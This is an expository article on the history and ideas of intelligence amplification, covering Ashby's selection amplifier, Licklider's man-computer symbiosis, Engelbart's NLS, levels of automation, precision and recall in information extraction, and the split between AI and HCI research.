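# Intelligence amplification: computers that extend human judgement, from the 1950s to today's knowledge-extraction systems

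## What is intelligence amplification, and what is it an alternative to?

Intelligence amplification (IA) is the use of machines, usually computers, to increase what a person can understand, solve and decide. The person still does the thinking, and the machine extends what they can find, remember, compare and work out. *Intelligence Amplification*, an online entry from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes the human as the thinking agent and the machine as a tool. The idea took shape in the 1950s and early 1960s in the work of the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart. Current uses include software that helps doctors diagnose illness, lawyers review documents and security analysts find possible intrusions.

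Intelligence amplification is an alternative to full automation, in which a machine carries a task from input to result and no person judges the individual outputs. It is not an alternative to artificial intelligence (AI) as such, because both approaches can use AI. For example, a program that recognises company names in text is AI by most definitions, and it works equally well in a system that supports a person's judgement and in one that does without it.

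### One task done three ways

Suppose an investigator has 10,000 documents from a company (e-mails, contracts, invoices) and needs a table showing who paid whom, how much, and when.

The investigator can do it by hand. At five minutes a document, that is about 830 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work. By the end the investigator will know the documents better than anyone else, but the quality of the reading will probably have declined. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, notes in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) that people find it very difficult to hold focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes. She was writing about long flights, but reading thousands of invoices is unlikely to be easier.

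Or the investigator can run a program that reads everything and produces a finished table. This is full automation, even though a person chose the question and will use the answer. If row 212 names the wrong payer, no step in the process would reveal the mistake.

In the third arrangement, the program finds the documents that mention payments, proposes rows for the table, and shows each row beside the passage it came from. The investigator accepts, corrects or rejects rows, and decides what the table is for. Partway through, the investigator might notice that payments cluster in the weeks before public tenders, and add a column for tender dates. The finished-table program would not have included that column, because nobody knew at the start to ask for it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) made this one of the two main aims of joining people to computers. He wanted computers to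 help people work out what a problem was, as well as solve it once it had been stated.

Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, located the gain in intelligence in the whole system, meaning the trained person together with the language, tools and methods that the person uses. He explicitly did not mean raising anyone's native intelligence. He measured the gain against what an unaided human could do. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, counted faster comprehension as an improvement alongside better comprehension. By that standard, the third arrangement amplifies intelligence if the investigator understands the payments sooner or more fully than by hand. It need not beat the program working alone, which is a separate and harder test.

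"Augmented intelligence" is a later business synonym for intelligence amplification. Some writers also use "intelligence amplification" for drugs and brain implants meant to raise a person's own mental capacity, which are a different subject. Cyberneticians who follow Ashby use the phrase in a technical sense. Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* defines it as a process whose power to select the right option exceeds that of whoever controls it, and gives the example of a chess program that learns to choose better moves than its programmer could. Such a program would meet this definition without making any person wiser, so the cybernetic sense is close to the opposite of Engelbart's.

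### Why a human in the loop is not enough

People often describe the third arrangement as having a "human in the loop". The term means only that a person must act at some step of a machine's process, and it is easy to build such a loop without amplifying the person's intelligence. For example, the program might fill in the table by itself except for 400 smudged faxes it cannot read, which the investigator types in. Or it might show its rows one at a time, without the source passages, and wait for the investigator to click "approve" for each one. Neither task helps the investigator understand the payments better.

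Licklider had already described the fax-typist's position in 1960. He wrote that in some large computer-centred information and control systems, the human operators were responsible mainly for functions that had proved infeasible to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". He called such systems "semi-automatic" because their builders had aimed at full automation and fallen short.

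A system can still count as intelligence amplification if people fill the gaps in its automation. In the partnership that Licklider hoped for, people would step in when something very improbable happened or when the computer had no routine for the case. But they would also set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria and judge what the machine produced, while the machine did the clerical work between decisions. The operators of a semi-automatic system do little beyond the tasks left over from automation.

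The tasks left over can also be the hardest part of the job. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial process control, argued that automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. The classic approach automates routine operation and leaves the person responsible for abnormal conditions. Three decades later, Cummings found that the predominant engineering view was still to automate as much as possible, and that many control engineers saw the human as "a mere disturbance in the system". Others accepted a human role grudgingly, because regulations required one or because something rare might go wrong. A person included for those reasons may have very little part in the system's judgements.

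One older approach was to divide work between people and machines according to what each does better. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, drew up a list that credited machines with speed, consistency and deduction, and people with induction, judgement and coping with variation. The IEEE entry still divides the work in much this way, assigning exhaustive search to machines and context and values to people. Cummings reports the objection that such a list mostly shows engineers where to substitute a machine for a person. The list also goes out of date. The version that Cummings prints rates machines poor at pattern recognition, a judgement that would now need qualifying.

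### Levels and stages of automation

There are many intermediate arrangements between a person doing everything by hand and doing nothing. The best-known attempt to order them is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed their levels of automation to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Cummings gives the scale with ten levels. The right-hand column applies each level to one row of the investigator's table.

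| Level | What the computer does | One row of the payments table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The investigator reads the document and writes the row |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The program lists every sum in the document that could be the payment |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the three likeliest |
| 4 | Suggests one | It puts forward a single payment |
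| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It enters the row once the investigator accepts it |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto | It enters the row after ten seconds unless the investigator objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It enters the row and sends a notice |
| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | It enters the row and keeps a log |
| 9 | Informs the person only if it decides to | It enters the row and reports only those it rates as doubtful |
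| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It delivers the finished table |

The scale helps to define the terms. Strictly speaking, a human is in the loop only up to level 5, because at level 6 the row is added even if the person does nothing. Level 10 is full automation, and levels 7 to 9 are too, in effect, unless somebody reads the notices or opens the log.

Amplification is harder to place on the scale. One investigator at level 5 may compare each proposed row with its passage and sometimes reject it, while another at the same level may approve 3,000 rows without checking them. Cummings explains that the scale mainly records who has the authority to make the final decision, and only to a much smaller degree how the person and the computer work together. Critics also complained that it came with no guidance for designers on how to use it, though according to the textbook the original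 report was never meant to provide any.

She credits the next refinement to Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who in 2000 split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For the investigator, the program might acquire information at level 7 or 8, sifting 10,000 documents down to the 1,500 that seem to mention payments. It might analyse at level 4, suggesting who paid whom. It could export the final table by itself, but choosing which payments deserve a formal inquiry could stay at level 1, leaving that decision to a person even though much of the other work is automated.

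It also shows where the person can lose authority without noticing. If the sifting step drops a document, the investigator never sees it and so can't choose it, even with full control over the choosing step.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks that even the refined scheme misleads. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he objects that designers working with a single line from human control to automation must give up some of one for each gain in the other, and that the line implies full automation is the goal. He notes that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the published levels. Shneiderman replaces the line with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so that a system can score high on both. His example is a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make more precise incisions in organs that are difficult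 to reach. The investigator's third arrangement would be another, since the program reads an enormous amount while the investigator can inspect any row and change the columns.

He does not think every system belongs in that corner. Airbags and anti-lock brakes need high automation and low human control, because there is no time for anyone to intervene. Piano playing and bicycle riding need the opposite, because the point is to do them oneself. He also sees danger in too much automation and in too much human control. The designers of an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX believed that it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control would be dangerous when landing, so a mechanical interlock rightly stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear detects the ground.

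Shneiderman argues from cases like these and does not measure control, so his two axes are more a way of thinking about designs than a finding about which ones work. They do show that more automation need not mean less human control. Some of this trade-off remains, though, because people have limited time. An investigator who is allowed to inspect 3,000 rows but has only an afternoon to do it has less control than the interface appears to give.

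### Measuring what a program gets out of text

The investigator's task is an example of knowledge extraction, turning text into structured facts, categories or findings that a person can search, count or reason from. Information extraction is the narrower job of pulling named items, relations or events into a fixed form, such as payer, payee, amount and date. Jurafsky and Martin's (2020) textbook chapter *Information Extraction* opens with an analyst at an investment firm who wants to know whether airline shares move the day after an airline announces a fare increase. Historical share prices are easy to get, but a person or program first has to extract the announcements from text.

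Three numbers measure how well a program does this. Suppose the documents contain 200 payments, and the program returns 150 rows, of which 120 are right.

Precision is the share of what the program returned that is correct: 120 / 150, or 80%.

Recall is the share of what it should have found that it did return: 120 / 200, or 60%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With these figures that is 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.69.

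The ordinary average would give 0.70, so the harmonic mean makes little difference here. It matters when precision and recall are far apart. If only one document in the 10,000 is relevant and a program returns all 10,000, its recall is 100% and its precision is 0.01%. The ordinary average is 50%, while F1 is 0.02%. Accuracy, the share of all documents that a program classifies correctly, is an even worse guide, because a program that returned nothing would be useless but still have an accuracy of 99.99%.

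Which of the two errors is worse depends on the user. Someone searching the web wants a first page free of rubbish and does not care about the thousands of good pages further down. An investigator will usually accept many false leads to avoid missing the one payment that matters, and so cares more about recall.

All these figures depend on somebody's decision about what counts as right. A University of Cambridge lecture on evaluating search engines gives the example of a sentence saying that at the heart of a speech was an attack on the wine lobby for playing down the role of red and white wine in drunk driving. The sentence closely matches the words of a query about wine and heart attacks, but it has nothing to do with what the searcher wanted to know. The lecture therefore measures relevance against the searcher's need rather than the query.

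The two kinds of error also differ in how easily a person can repair them. If the investigator checks all 150 rows against their passages and deletes the 30 wrong ones, precision rises to 100%. Recall stays at 60% because the 80 missed payments are not on the list, so F1 reaches only 0.75. To find those payments, the investigator needs access to the documents themselves, for instance through a search box, and time to search them.

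## Where did the idea come from?

In a July 1945 *Atlantic Monthly* article, "As We May Think", the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a machine for moving through documents quickly. He thought that researchers were producing more than anyone could consult, and he put much of the blame on indexes, which he considered artificial because human memory moves from one item to the next by association. His device, the memex, was a desk with screens on top and a microfilm library inside. Its owner could call up two documents side by side and press a key to link them permanently. A series of linked documents formed a trail, which the owner could name, reopen years later or copy for a friend.

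Bush illustrated the memex with a reader who wants to know why the short Turkish bow seemed to do better than the English longbow in the Crusades. The reader links an encyclopaedia article to a passage in a history book, branches off into textbooks on elasticity when the bow's materials turn out to matter, and adds a page of handwritten analysis. Nobody built the memex, but Engelbart reprinted Bush's description in his 1962 report. He remarked that a person could do much the same with ordinary photographic equipment and a filing system, but too slowly for anyone to have the patience.

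### Ashby's selection amplifier

Bush wrote that in consulting a record "the prime action of use is selection". Eleven years later, Ashby (1956) equated intelligence with selection. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, he set out to show that people of average ability could build a machine to solve problems beyond any human intellect. He was thinking mainly of social and economic problems, because he believed people had built a civilisation they could no longer understand.

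Ashby argued that looking for a genius would not help, since intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. It would be like the Romans trying to overcome a shortage of muscle by breeding stronger slaves. The steam engine ended that shortage, and a modern workman could control a thousand horsepower while his own body supplied about a tenth of one. Ashby wrote that a thinker with an amplifier of the same ratio, 10,000 to one, would have an IQ of a million. That figure is rhetorical, because IQ scores place people relative to one another and can't meaningfully be multiplied.

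Ashby set aside the question of what intelligence "really" is. He started from the fact that we have problems and want answers, and he argued that answers are easy to produce. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 binary digits are enough to specify it. A gas molecule's swerves after each collision can be read as binary digits, with left as 0 and right as 1. Ashby calculated that, read this way, the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than 100,000 times a second. They also produce the false equations of the same length. A child doodling symbols produces true and false equations too, but the false ones stop appearing as the child learns mathematics, because the child is now selecting and so produces less. For Ashby, solving a problem always meant making an appropriate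 selection from a set of possibilities.

Ashby then took up the objection that a selecting machine can select only what its designer made it select. He answered with the example of a factory stoker. A medieval engineer who knew about levers and pulleys would have said that no machine could give out more work than a man put in. Yet a stoker keeps a whole factory turning by shovelling coal. First he lifts coal into the furnace, then the burning coal raises steam and drives the wheels. Neither stage creates energy, but the amount of energy in the second does not depend on the amount in the first.

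Selection can also work in two stages. A gardener who chooses a sieve is selecting the thing that will select the stones. Ashby measured the gain in bits, where picking one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits. Suppose he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. That choice directs his secretary to find Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

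The arithmetic is right, but bits are a loose measure of judgement because they record the size of the set that a selector chose from, however easy the choice was. Most people would say that choosing the better plumber takes more intelligence than looking up a number, yet by Ashby's count the secretary who looked up the number did over fifteen times as much selection. According to the introduction to a later reprint of the paper, amplifying selection amplifies intelligence to the extent that selection is the essence of intelligence.

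The secretary is a person, but Ashby wanted the second stage to run by itself. His method, selection by equilibrium, connects X, the system that needs changing, to S, the machine that solves the problem. One channel signals to S whether X meets a condition the designer has chosen, and another lets S alter X. The designer builds S so that it can come to rest only while the condition is met. Until then, S keeps changing and so keeps disturbing X. A source of random variation, such as a noisy vacuum tube, supplies the changes, so the designer need not have thought of them.

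The proof that this works is short. Suppose that X and S together settle into a state and stay there. S is then at rest, which is impossible while the report is no, so the report must be yes and X meets the condition. This guarantees that any state in which the pair settles is a solution, but not that a solution exists or that the search will reach one in a reasonable time.

Ashby had a working example, the homeostat. It had four needles and four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another through feedback. The condition was that all the needles stay steady at the centre. If a bystander upset the settings, the machine ran through new ones until the needles steadied. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without working out which would be stable. By the telephone measure, picking one of 300,000 is a selection of about 18 bits,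 or fewer if many of the combinations would do.

For a social problem, X would be the real economy. Ashby's sample condition was an organisation that stays stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. Once built and connected, S would reject state after state "without further reference to the designer". The investigator with the payments table checks each row and may change the question halfway through, but Ashby's designer does neither, and nobody has to understand the economy any better at the end.

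Such a machine would clearly exceed its designer in one sense, since it would find an arrangement that the designer could not, but only against a criterion that the designer supplied. If some arrangement met all three conditions by putting the unemployed in prison camps, S would come to rest there, because the report would be yes. The designer could add a fourth condition, but would have to think of it first, and people are least likely to foresee the drawbacks of solutions they don't understand.

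In an earlier paper, on whether a mechanical chess-player could outplay its designer, Ashby argued that a machine can show more design than its designer put in, provided that it can take in information from its own experience. This partly answers the objection that nothing comes out except what went in. But experience can only show which moves lead to checkmate, and people still have to supply the aim of reaching it. Ashby thought this a small difficulty, because in social problems what people want "is often simple enough in aim" and the hard part is finding the means. If he was wrong, his amplifier does not help with choosing aims, which is where people most need help.

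### How long would Ashby's machine take?

Ashby expected a different objection, that random search would never finish, and he devoted the second half of the paper to it. He first estimated that with ten chessmen a side and six squares open to each, there were about 6¹⁰ possibilities at every step and 6⁴⁰ for two moves by each player. A machine testing a million a second would need nearly a billion billion years. (He greatly overcounted, because a player moves only one man at a time. Each turn offers about 60 choices, so four turns make 60⁴, or 13 million, sequences, which the same machine could test in 13 seconds.) He called any such product an upper bound and looked for ways to get below it.

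One way is to search in a model. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams located Neptune with pencil and paper in a few months, whereas searching by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Ashby recommended models for their speed, but for the economic problem, using one would also avoid testing a machine's random changes on real people.

Constraints also shrink the search. Four separate objects have 24 degrees of freedom, while the four legs of a chair have only 6 because they move together. When small changes to an aircraft's design have small effects, the designer can work steadily towards the best version instead of testing every one. Someone who knows similar problems can avoid areas unlikely to contain solutions. In a small example of Ashby's, knowing how the solutions cluster cuts the average search from 3.6 trials to 2.4.

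He expected most from selecting by components. Imagine a problem with a thousand parts, each of which could take any of a hundred values.

| Method | Tests needed | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| Try every combination | 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰ | About 10¹⁹⁹³ years |
| Settle each part separately | 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 | A little over a day |
| Halve the remaining possibilities each time | log₂ 10²⁰⁰⁰, or about 6,640 | Under two hours |

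A faster machine hardly helps with the first method, which would still take about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years at a trillion tests a second. The last row is Ashby's lower bound, the number of yes-or-no signals needed to write down the solution.

The saving is enormous, but the machine can settle the parts separately only if it can tell that part 1 is right while the other 999 are still wrong. Ashby thought that social and economic systems had enough parts that were independent, at least for a time, because such parts are common in the physical world. He admitted that nobody had adequately explored the question, and concluded only that "the possibility that the method will work is still open".

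### Licklider's partnership

Licklider wanted the person to stay at the machine and think with it, while Ashby's designer could leave once the machine was running. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it covers cases such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva lives and feeds inside the fig, and the tree cannot reproduce without the insect. Licklider imagined people and computers as unlike partners, each supplying something the other lacked, whereas older machines had only extended a person's arm or eye.

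His evidence that thinkers needed such a partner came from his own work. He could find no time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what "one moderately technical person", himself, did during working hours. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, which meant looking for information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, and no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures, then saw the answer in a few seconds.

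Licklider's study of his own working time is thin evidence. It covers one person, who sorted his own hours into thinking and preparation, and nobody checked the sorting. He soon found that his main activity was keeping records, so he gave up the detailed log he had planned, which would have had to include the record-keeping itself. He admitted that the sampling was inadequate. The line between thinking and preparation is also doubtful, since someone who plots a graph by hand may notice an odd point along the way, and it is hard to say whether that was clerical work.

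If the 85% figure is right and a machine could do that share of the work instantly, an hour's work would take nine minutes, and the thinker would get through about 6.7 times as much. That is an upper limit, because it leaves no time for instructing the machine or checking its output. Licklider also noticed that, to an embarrassing extent, he had been choosing what to attempt by whether the clerical work was feasible. A person relieved of that work might take on different problems, a change that a count of hours saved would not measure.

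In Licklider's division of labour, people set the goals and judged the results. The computer would do more than the word "clerical" suggests. It would turn a hypothesis into a model and test the model against data, simulate mechanisms so that the person could watch them, and plot the same figures in several ways if the person was unsure what to look for. It would also make elementary evaluations of suggested courses of action where there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis. It would attempt diagnosis and the recognition of patterns and relevance, but would "accept a clearly secondary status" in those tasks. Licklider expected the boundary between the two roles to blur. If a person and a computer both recalled relevant precedents, and the computer then proposed what the person had already intuitively decided, it would be hard to say whose decision it was.

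Hardly any of this was possible in 1960, and Licklider spent half the paper on the obstacles. A large computer was too fast and too expensive for one person to use alone, so many users would have to share it. He imagined "thinking centers", 10 or 15 years off, that would combine a library with a computer and be wired to one another and to their users. Storing a technical literature would take billions of bits and, at 1960 prices, billions of dollars, so he proposed storing only the numbers and references and leaving the rest in books. Computers also needed better ways to find what they had stored. He described Fredkin's "trie" memory, in which the computer looks up a word by following a branching path one letter at a time, so words with the same beginning share storage.

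Licklider thought that language might be the most serious obstacle. People could give each other a goal, but they had to specify every step for a computer. A person travelling from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, doesn't plan the route in detail before leaving. He saw two ways forward: programs that work out their own steps towards a goal, and ready-made routines that a user can call up by name and combine. Equipment was the remaining problem, because no computer offered anything as convenient as a pencil and pad. He wanted a desk surface on which the person and the machine could both draw. He also wanted machines that could recognise about 2,000 spoken words, partly because he thought a military commander could hardly leave work to learn to type.

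Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. To avoid arguing with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. He noted that Gelernter's geometry program already proved theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high-school students and made similar mistakes. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. If symbiosis took five years to develop, that left 15 years to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he wrote, but he expected those years to be the most creative in human history.

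The case for building such systems still holds, since even ten good years might justify five of development, but it depends on how long the interim lasts, which people still dispute. Unlike the fig tree and its insect, which go on needing each other, Licklider's two partners need each other only while each can do something the other cannot, and he expected that people would eventually lose that advantage. He assigned even goal-setting to people with the qualification "at least in the early years".

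### Engelbart's system

Engelbart expected improvements to continue for as long as any of the dozens of disciplines that could contribute kept advancing, not just for an interim period. He called the combination of person, tools and methods the H-LAM/T system, a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. By language he meant both the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols for them. Engelbart pointed out that an adult from a society without cars has the same senses and muscles as a city driver but cannot drive through traffic. Learning to do so takes many small steps, each depending on the ones before.

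A person's abilities form a hierarchy. Writing a memo involves planning it, working out the content, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it, as well as the ability to do each of these at the right time. Each of these abilities breaks down into smaller processes, and the same small processes occur in very different tasks. Some processes happen entirely in the person and some entirely in a tool, but most combine the two.

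Engelbart illustrated the consequences of this with an imagined writing machine, a fast electric typewriter that adds an invisible code to each printed character. When the user passes a pencil-shaped scanner over a line from an old draft, the machine types the line again.

The direct gain is small, since the machine only saves some retyping. But when retyping takes little effort, a writer can quickly write a first draft in any order and assemble a better one from the pieces. Easier rearrangement also lets the writer follow a more complicated line of thought without getting lost. It makes it practical to keep special files that feed into current work, and those files make further procedures possible. A change low in the hierarchy thus alters the abilities above it, and a new ability higher up can make use of a simple skill that had no use before. Engelbart therefore wanted to redesign the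 whole system together, and he doubted that anyone could judge a tool apart from the way people work with it.

He also tested the idea in reverse. It was easier to make writing worse than better, so he and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and used it to write a passage. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and had to make the letters larger when they hurried. Writing the passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm.

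Engelbart used the brick experiment to support the hypothesis that the means people use to handle symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their capacity for thought. He suggested that if every pencil had been as heavy as a brick, record-keeping, commerce and government would have developed differently, and fewer people would have tried out complicated new ideas. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that a clumsy tool slows down writing, since nobody's concepts changed while they held the brick. Engelbart claimed only that it gave his hypothesis a little intuitive support.

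Members of the project joked several times that they were looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term they traced to Ashby. Engelbart at first rejected it. He thought nobody was going to make people more intelligent, and the only hope was to better match the intelligence people already had to the problems they faced.

Engelbart changed his mind about the term "intelligence amplification" after asking where the intelligence in a computer is. A machine that does something sophisticated is built in layers, from program statements down through circuits to transistors and the physics beneath, and each layer is an organisation of simpler parts. Since no single layer contains the intelligence, Engelbart concluded that it comes from the organisation, and he supposed that the same is true of human intelligence and nerve cells. If so, organising a person's existing abilities together with tools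 and methods could produce more intelligence without altering the person's brain. He accepted the term on that understanding, and attributed the amplified intelligence to the resulting H-LAM/T system.

If the system has the intelligence, it might improve while the person in it understands less and less. Ashby's amplifier is the extreme case, because it has no person in it. Engelbart assumed that when a person makes the key decision on a complex problem, it will come from the state of that person's own mental structure, and that the basic purpose of everything the system has done up to then is to develop that structure. By this standard, a system that gave good answers to a user who didn't understand them would have failed at its basic purpose, though Engelbart did not present the idea as a safeguard. The standard is hard to apply, because an observer can check an answer much more easily than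 someone's understanding.

### NLS and what its builders measured

Engelbart's report includes a fictional demonstration to help readers picture the future. In it, a character named Joe says that three augmented people working together are perhaps ten times as effective as three without the computer, and that fifteen hours of training are enough to give newcomers valuable new abilities. These figures are easy to mistake for results.

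Engelbart proposed to start the real research with computer programmers. Their work is difficult, its raw material is already in a form that a computer can process, and a finished program can be judged by whether it works. Better programming tools would also speed up the research, since the researchers had programs to write. He had earlier recommended starting with controlled experiments on specially trained subjects, but now preferred to let a group of four to six people work freely on improving their own work. He said that any headway would be visible without sophisticated measurement, and that if no gains were obvious after a year or so, it would be time to bring in "more science".

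The result was NLS, short for oN-Line System, at the Stanford Research Institute in California. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) described twelve workstations sharing one computer, ten of them normally in the researchers' offices. Each had a television screen, a keyboard, a five-key pad for the left hand and a small pointing device on wheels called a mouse. Users broke all their text into numbered statements arranged as an outline, and could link any statement to any other. They could then choose to see only the top two levels of a file, only the first line of each statement, or only the statements that contained the word "memory" within four words of "allocation". A skilled user might change the view several times in a few seconds.

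NLS recognisably carried Bush's trail-making over from microfilm to a computer. It could find, rearrange and filter what people had written, but people still had to read it themselves. Engelbart and English expected a question-answering service to be a great help in studying documents, but said they did not have one.

They presented the system in December 1968 at the Fall Joint Computer Conference in San Francisco. The live public demonstration lasted 90 minutes, according to notes on the history article *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*. It showed people editing, linking and sharing documents on a screen, which few people had done at the time. The laboratory later grew to about 50 people, according to the Computer History Museum, which contrasts the laboratory's approach with the artificial intelligence research of the day. Because the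 designers gave the demonstration themselves, on material they had chosen, it could show that such work was possible but not how much it improved anyone's thinking.

The way the group worked could not settle the matter either. Engelbart and English wrote that "the research group is also the subject group". They called this bootstrapping. The group's assignment was to develop tools that would make it better at that assignment. This gave them long daily experience of the system and a strong reason to fix whatever annoyed them, but there was no comparison group, and the people who judged the tools had built them. It is also unclear how fully they used the system. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, by 1968 the team was using NLS for all aspects of its knowledge work. But the group's paper from that year describes doing all the work on line as a goal, on a computer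 system that was "just (at this writing) becoming operational".

The group did measure how quickly people could point at things on a screen. *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation* (English, Engelbart and Berman, 1967) compared the mouse with a light pen, a joystick, a pivoting arm called a Grafacon and a lever moved with the knee. A pattern of x's appeared at a random place on the screen. The subject struck the space bar, reached for the device and selected the x, or group of x's, in the middle. The computer recorded the pointer's position every hundredth of a second. Eight people who already knew the system did two sets of 32 selections on each device, one for single characters and one for words, then went through the devices again in reverse order. Three newcomers did 80 selections on each device without practice.

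Experienced users were faster and more accurate with the mouse than with any other device in the test. Newcomers did better with the light pen and the knee lever. The lever had the advantage that users could keep both hands on the keyboard. English and colleagues concluded that a device's appeal to beginners is a poor guide to its value, which fits Engelbart's insistence on training.

The study tested eleven subjects on particular models of each device, so its results do not show that mice in general are best, and English and colleagues warned against reading them that way. Card, English and Burr (1978) wrote that the study gave no indication of how variable its measurements were and had not investigated the effect of distance to the target. The second criticism is not quite fair, since the 1967 paper reports plotting the results against starting distance and finding no significant correlation,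 though it does not print the plot.

English and colleagues acknowledged that this work was far removed from intellect, and wrote that its value "must be measured in the improvement it thus provides in higher-level performance". Engelbart had suggested suitable tests in 1962, such as how quickly a programmer can build a working program to a given specification, or understand someone else's complex program and find its flaws. Neither the 1967 nor the 1968 paper reports such a test. Engelbart and English based their claim that structured text helped people to think on the group's experience. They had found it "fairly universal" that people disliked reading the numbered statements at first but later preferred them to ordinary print.

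## How did amplification and artificial intelligence come to be seen as rivals?

While Engelbart's group was building NLS at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), the mathematician John McCarthy was setting up the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. McCarthy had introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in the call for participation in a 1956 workshop. John Markoff, a longtime *New York Times* technology reporter, made the two laboratories central to his 2015 book *Machines of Loving Grace*. His *Two computer scientists, two visions* (2024) describes them as pursuing opposite aims on either side of Stanford University. McCarthy hoped to build, within a decade, a machine with all the physical and mental capabilities of a person. Engelbart wanted to extend the capabilities that people already had. In *Turning the lens on robotics reporting*, a 2016 Robohub interview about the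 book, Markoff adds that the two research communities that grew out of these laboratories "don't really speak to each other".

### One funder, two fields

Both laboratories depended on ARPA, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Licklider became director of its computing office in 1962, and Engelbart's laboratory began receiving ARPA money the next year. The office also helped to establish AI as an academic field by funding a growing number of AI laboratories. For example, funding for Project MAC at MIT rose from $14 million in 1963 to more than $20 million a year in the late 1960s, at 2009 prices (Grudin, 2009, *AI and HCI*). Some of that money paid for work on sharing one computer among many users, which Engelbart also needed. Grudin finds it ironic that Licklider funded AI research without being convinced by the researchers' vision. But Licklider had accepted that machines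 would dominate in the distant future and proposed his partnership between people and computers only for the years before then, so it was consistent for him to fund both.

Many AI researchers expected machines to match human intelligence within a few years or decades. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Ten years later *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Anyone who believed this had little reason to spend a career on text editors and screen layouts, because intelligent machines would soon solve those problems too. Grudin thinks such predictions helped keep AI apart from human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and that took up much of Engelbart's subject. The fields also worked on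 different timescales. AI needed expensive machines and patient sponsors, mostly governments, while HCI looked for quick improvements to equipment that many people would soon own.

The two fields competed for money and students, and Grudin argues that HCI did well when AI did badly. When early AI programs disappointed around 1960, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory looked for new uses for its huge computers and let a graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, use them to write Sketchpad, which introduced the first graphical user interface. After governments cut AI budgets in the 1970s, influential HCI laboratories formed at IBM, Bell Labs and elsewhere. AI money returned in the 1980s. MCC, a research consortium that American companies founded in response to Japan's AI programme, then turned down some HCI projects because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity.

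### The end of Engelbart's laboratory

Engelbart's laboratory did not lose out to AI in this way. ARPA stopped funding it in 1974, according to Bardini and Friedewald's *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002), but AI was losing support at about the same time. ARPA ended its large programme on speech understanding in 1975. According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, pressure from Congress for militarily useful results led the agency to shift its emphasis from basic research towards applications, and interactive computing lost ground to military command and control.

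Bardini and Friedewald put more weight on problems the laboratory created for itself. In 1967 Engelbart volunteered it to run the information centre for the ARPANET, the network ARPA was building to connect its computer centres. He hoped that people who came for the library would stay to use NLS, but most wanted only a library, and some saw little need even for that. By then the laboratory had added electronic mail to NLS, along with the Journal, a permanent record of messages and documents that users could link together. The Journal collected more than 30,000 entries in five years, but neither feature spread beyond the laboratory, because simpler mail programs were good enough for everyone else. In 1973 Richard Watson, one of the laboratory's managers, admitted in a memo that the staff had often perceived the network's needs "in NLS terms" and so failed to meet the actual ones. Bootstrapping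 had worked well while the builders were also the users, but it was a poor guide to what people with other jobs needed.

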